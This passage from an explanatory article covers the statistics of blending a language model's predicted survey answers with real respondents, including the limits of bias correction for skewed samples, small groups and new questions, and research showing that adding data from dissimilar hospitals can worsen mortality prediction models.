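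Asking people every question worked better than leaving half the questions to Claude. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people every question and blending in Claude's predictions was equivalent to surveying 81 people. Asking 100 people half the questions and having Claude predict the rest was equivalent to surveying 72.

### What the correction can't fix

The correction makes the model agree with the sample, so the sample must be representative. Suppose the ministry recruits its 500 people from the forum of keen gamblers, where only 55% would take the $50, and nothing in their profiles reveals the hobby. The model predicts 58% for them, as it does for everyone, so the ministry subtracts 3 points and reports 55%, which is further from the true share of 70%. Wei and Zhu point out that the method doesn't correct skew caused by people refusing to answer, and that the survey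 and the larger file must describe the same population in the same way.

Small groups are hard to estimate accurately even with a good sample. A group that makes up 5% of the public will have about 25 members among the 500, and even with a correlation of 0.6, its margin of error is about 14 points. Applying the overall correction to every group avoids this noise but can skew the estimates. When Krsteski and colleagues did this with the food survey, the error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women, whose answers the model had already predicted fairly well.

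For groups, it may be better to give the model the overall result. In Bang and colleagues' tests, putting this result in the prompt raised Claude Fable 5.2's worth from 27 members of the group to 163. Adding 25 real members raised it to 186, while the same 25 people combined with statistical methods that didn't use a language model were worth at most 46. These figures are averages over twenty groups, mostly on political questions, and don't guarantee an accurate answer for any one group.

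A correction may also fail on a new question. Suppose a model overestimates support for a fuel tax by 8 points. Subtracting 8 points from its next prediction helps only if the model makes a similar mistake on that question. If it underestimates support for banning gas stoves by 5 points, the same adjustment leaves the prediction 13 points too low. Hullman and colleagues make a similar objection to studies that check a model on one task and then trust it on related ones.

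The same problem affects estimates of how many human respondents a model can replace. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was as informative as about 58 respondents on American opinion questions, but no model they tested was as informative as much more than 20 on whether pupils would answer a mathematics question correctly. A school that used the figure of 58 for mathematics questions would report a margin of error roughly 40% too small.

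### When adding data makes predictions worse

Developers often just combine two datasets and train on both. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied what happens when the added data come from a different population. They trained models to predict which intensive-care patients would die, using records from twelve American hospitals. They scored each model by how often it assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.

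For one hospital, a simple model trained on its own patients scored 0.842. Adding patients from the three most similar hospitals raised the score to 0.855, while adding patients from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. More data reduces noise, but data from a different population also pulls the model towards that population's patterns. But at another hospital, a neural network improved slightly even with data from the least similar hospitals.

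To measure how similar two hospitals' patients were, Shen, Raji and Chen trained a classifier to tell them apart. The more easily it did so, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to perform at the other, though the correlation was only −0.30. Differences in patients' age, sex and race didn't significantly predict performance, so matching two datasets on demographics may not show whether it is safe to combine them.

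Pooling a small random sample with a large skewed one can also make estimates of preferences less accurate. Suppose a researcher has 500 random answers to a yes/no question and 5,000 forum replies that are skewed by 5 percentage points. The random answers alone have a typical error of 2.2 points. Pooling all 5,500 raises the error to 4.6 points, because there are ten times as many forum replies as random answers. If the researcher instead gives all the forum replies together the weight of 98 random answers, as in Bang and colleagues' blending method, the error falls to 2.0 points. But choosing that weight requires a good estimate of the forum's skew, which has to come from human answers to similar questions.
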